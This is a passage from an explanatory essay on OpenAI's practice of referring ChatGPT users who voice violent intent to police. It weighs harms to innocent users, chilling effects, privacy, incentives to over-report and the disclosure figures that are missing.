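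Brinsa (2026), who examined two of Anthropic's referrals in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that the company has no such published test. OpenAI's rule is better in this respect because users can read it and critics can ask whether the company followed it. But it is still rather vague, and terms such as "credible" leave most of the decision to the reviewers. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised OpenAI in the spring for giving little detail about the system behind the rule.

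A police visit can also do harm even if nobody is arrested. Armed officers at the door may frighten a person in a mental health crisis into doing something worse, and neighbours may assume the person did something wrong. OpenAI can't withdraw what it has told the police, whereas it can restore a banned account if the user appeals.

### People who stop confiding

Some people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts that they would never act on and would be ashamed to tell a friend. If they expect to be reported, they may stop. This would mostly affect harmless people, who are the great majority of those who write such things. Those who stop would also lose a chance of getting help, because OpenAI trains ChatGPT to calm such conversations and direct users to local support.

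There is much less evidence of this effect than of attacks. It is hard to observe because a person who decides not to type something leaves no record. A company could test for it roughly by comparing how often users raised violent thoughts before and after publicity about police referrals, though the news would also change what people wanted to talk about.

OpenAI seems to accept the argument for people who might harm themselves. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that the company's rule on notifying the police covers harm to others, while users in distress get crisis resources and encouragement to contact somebody they trust. This distinction is sensible for most users, but it is harder to apply to someone who wants to kill others and also to die, as some mass attackers do.

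The privacy objection goes beyond individual harm. Police normally need legal authority to read someone's private messages. A company that scans everyone's conversations and volunteers what it finds can give police much of the same information without a court considering whether the search was justified. The company follows its own rules, which it can change without a vote, and it may respond to bad publicity by reporting more people. After Tumbler Ridge, a company that misses an attacker can expect dozens of lawsuits, but a harmless user visited by police may never find out which company reported them.

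That imbalance will tend to make companies report too much, even if OpenAI reported too little in June 2025. Putting the threshold in law would help somewhat, particularly if the law also required companies to account for reports that turned out to be wrong.

A company can also act without reporting a user to the police. In October, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and would be able to end conversations in which a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. These measures limit what the model contributes, though the user can continue with another chatbot.

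### The figures that would settle more of this

O'Leary said ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so two hundred referrals in a quarter is at most about one per million users. OpenAI is therefore not routinely sending the police to people's homes. The number shows little else because, as Rijo points out, OpenAI did not disclose figures for earlier quarters, the countries involved, or how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

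OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to specific figures.

The most useful addition would be the number of accounts that OpenAI bans for violence but does not report, since the Tumbler Ridge account was one of these. If the company banned 400 such accounts in a quarter and referred 200, it would be reporting half. If it banned 20,000 and referred 200, it would be reporting one in a hundred, and an outside reviewer could read a sample of the rest to see how many resemble the June 2025 account.

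Police forces would have to tell OpenAI what they found when they followed up its referrals. Otherwise, the company can count the referrals but can't work out how many sent officers to somebody harmless.
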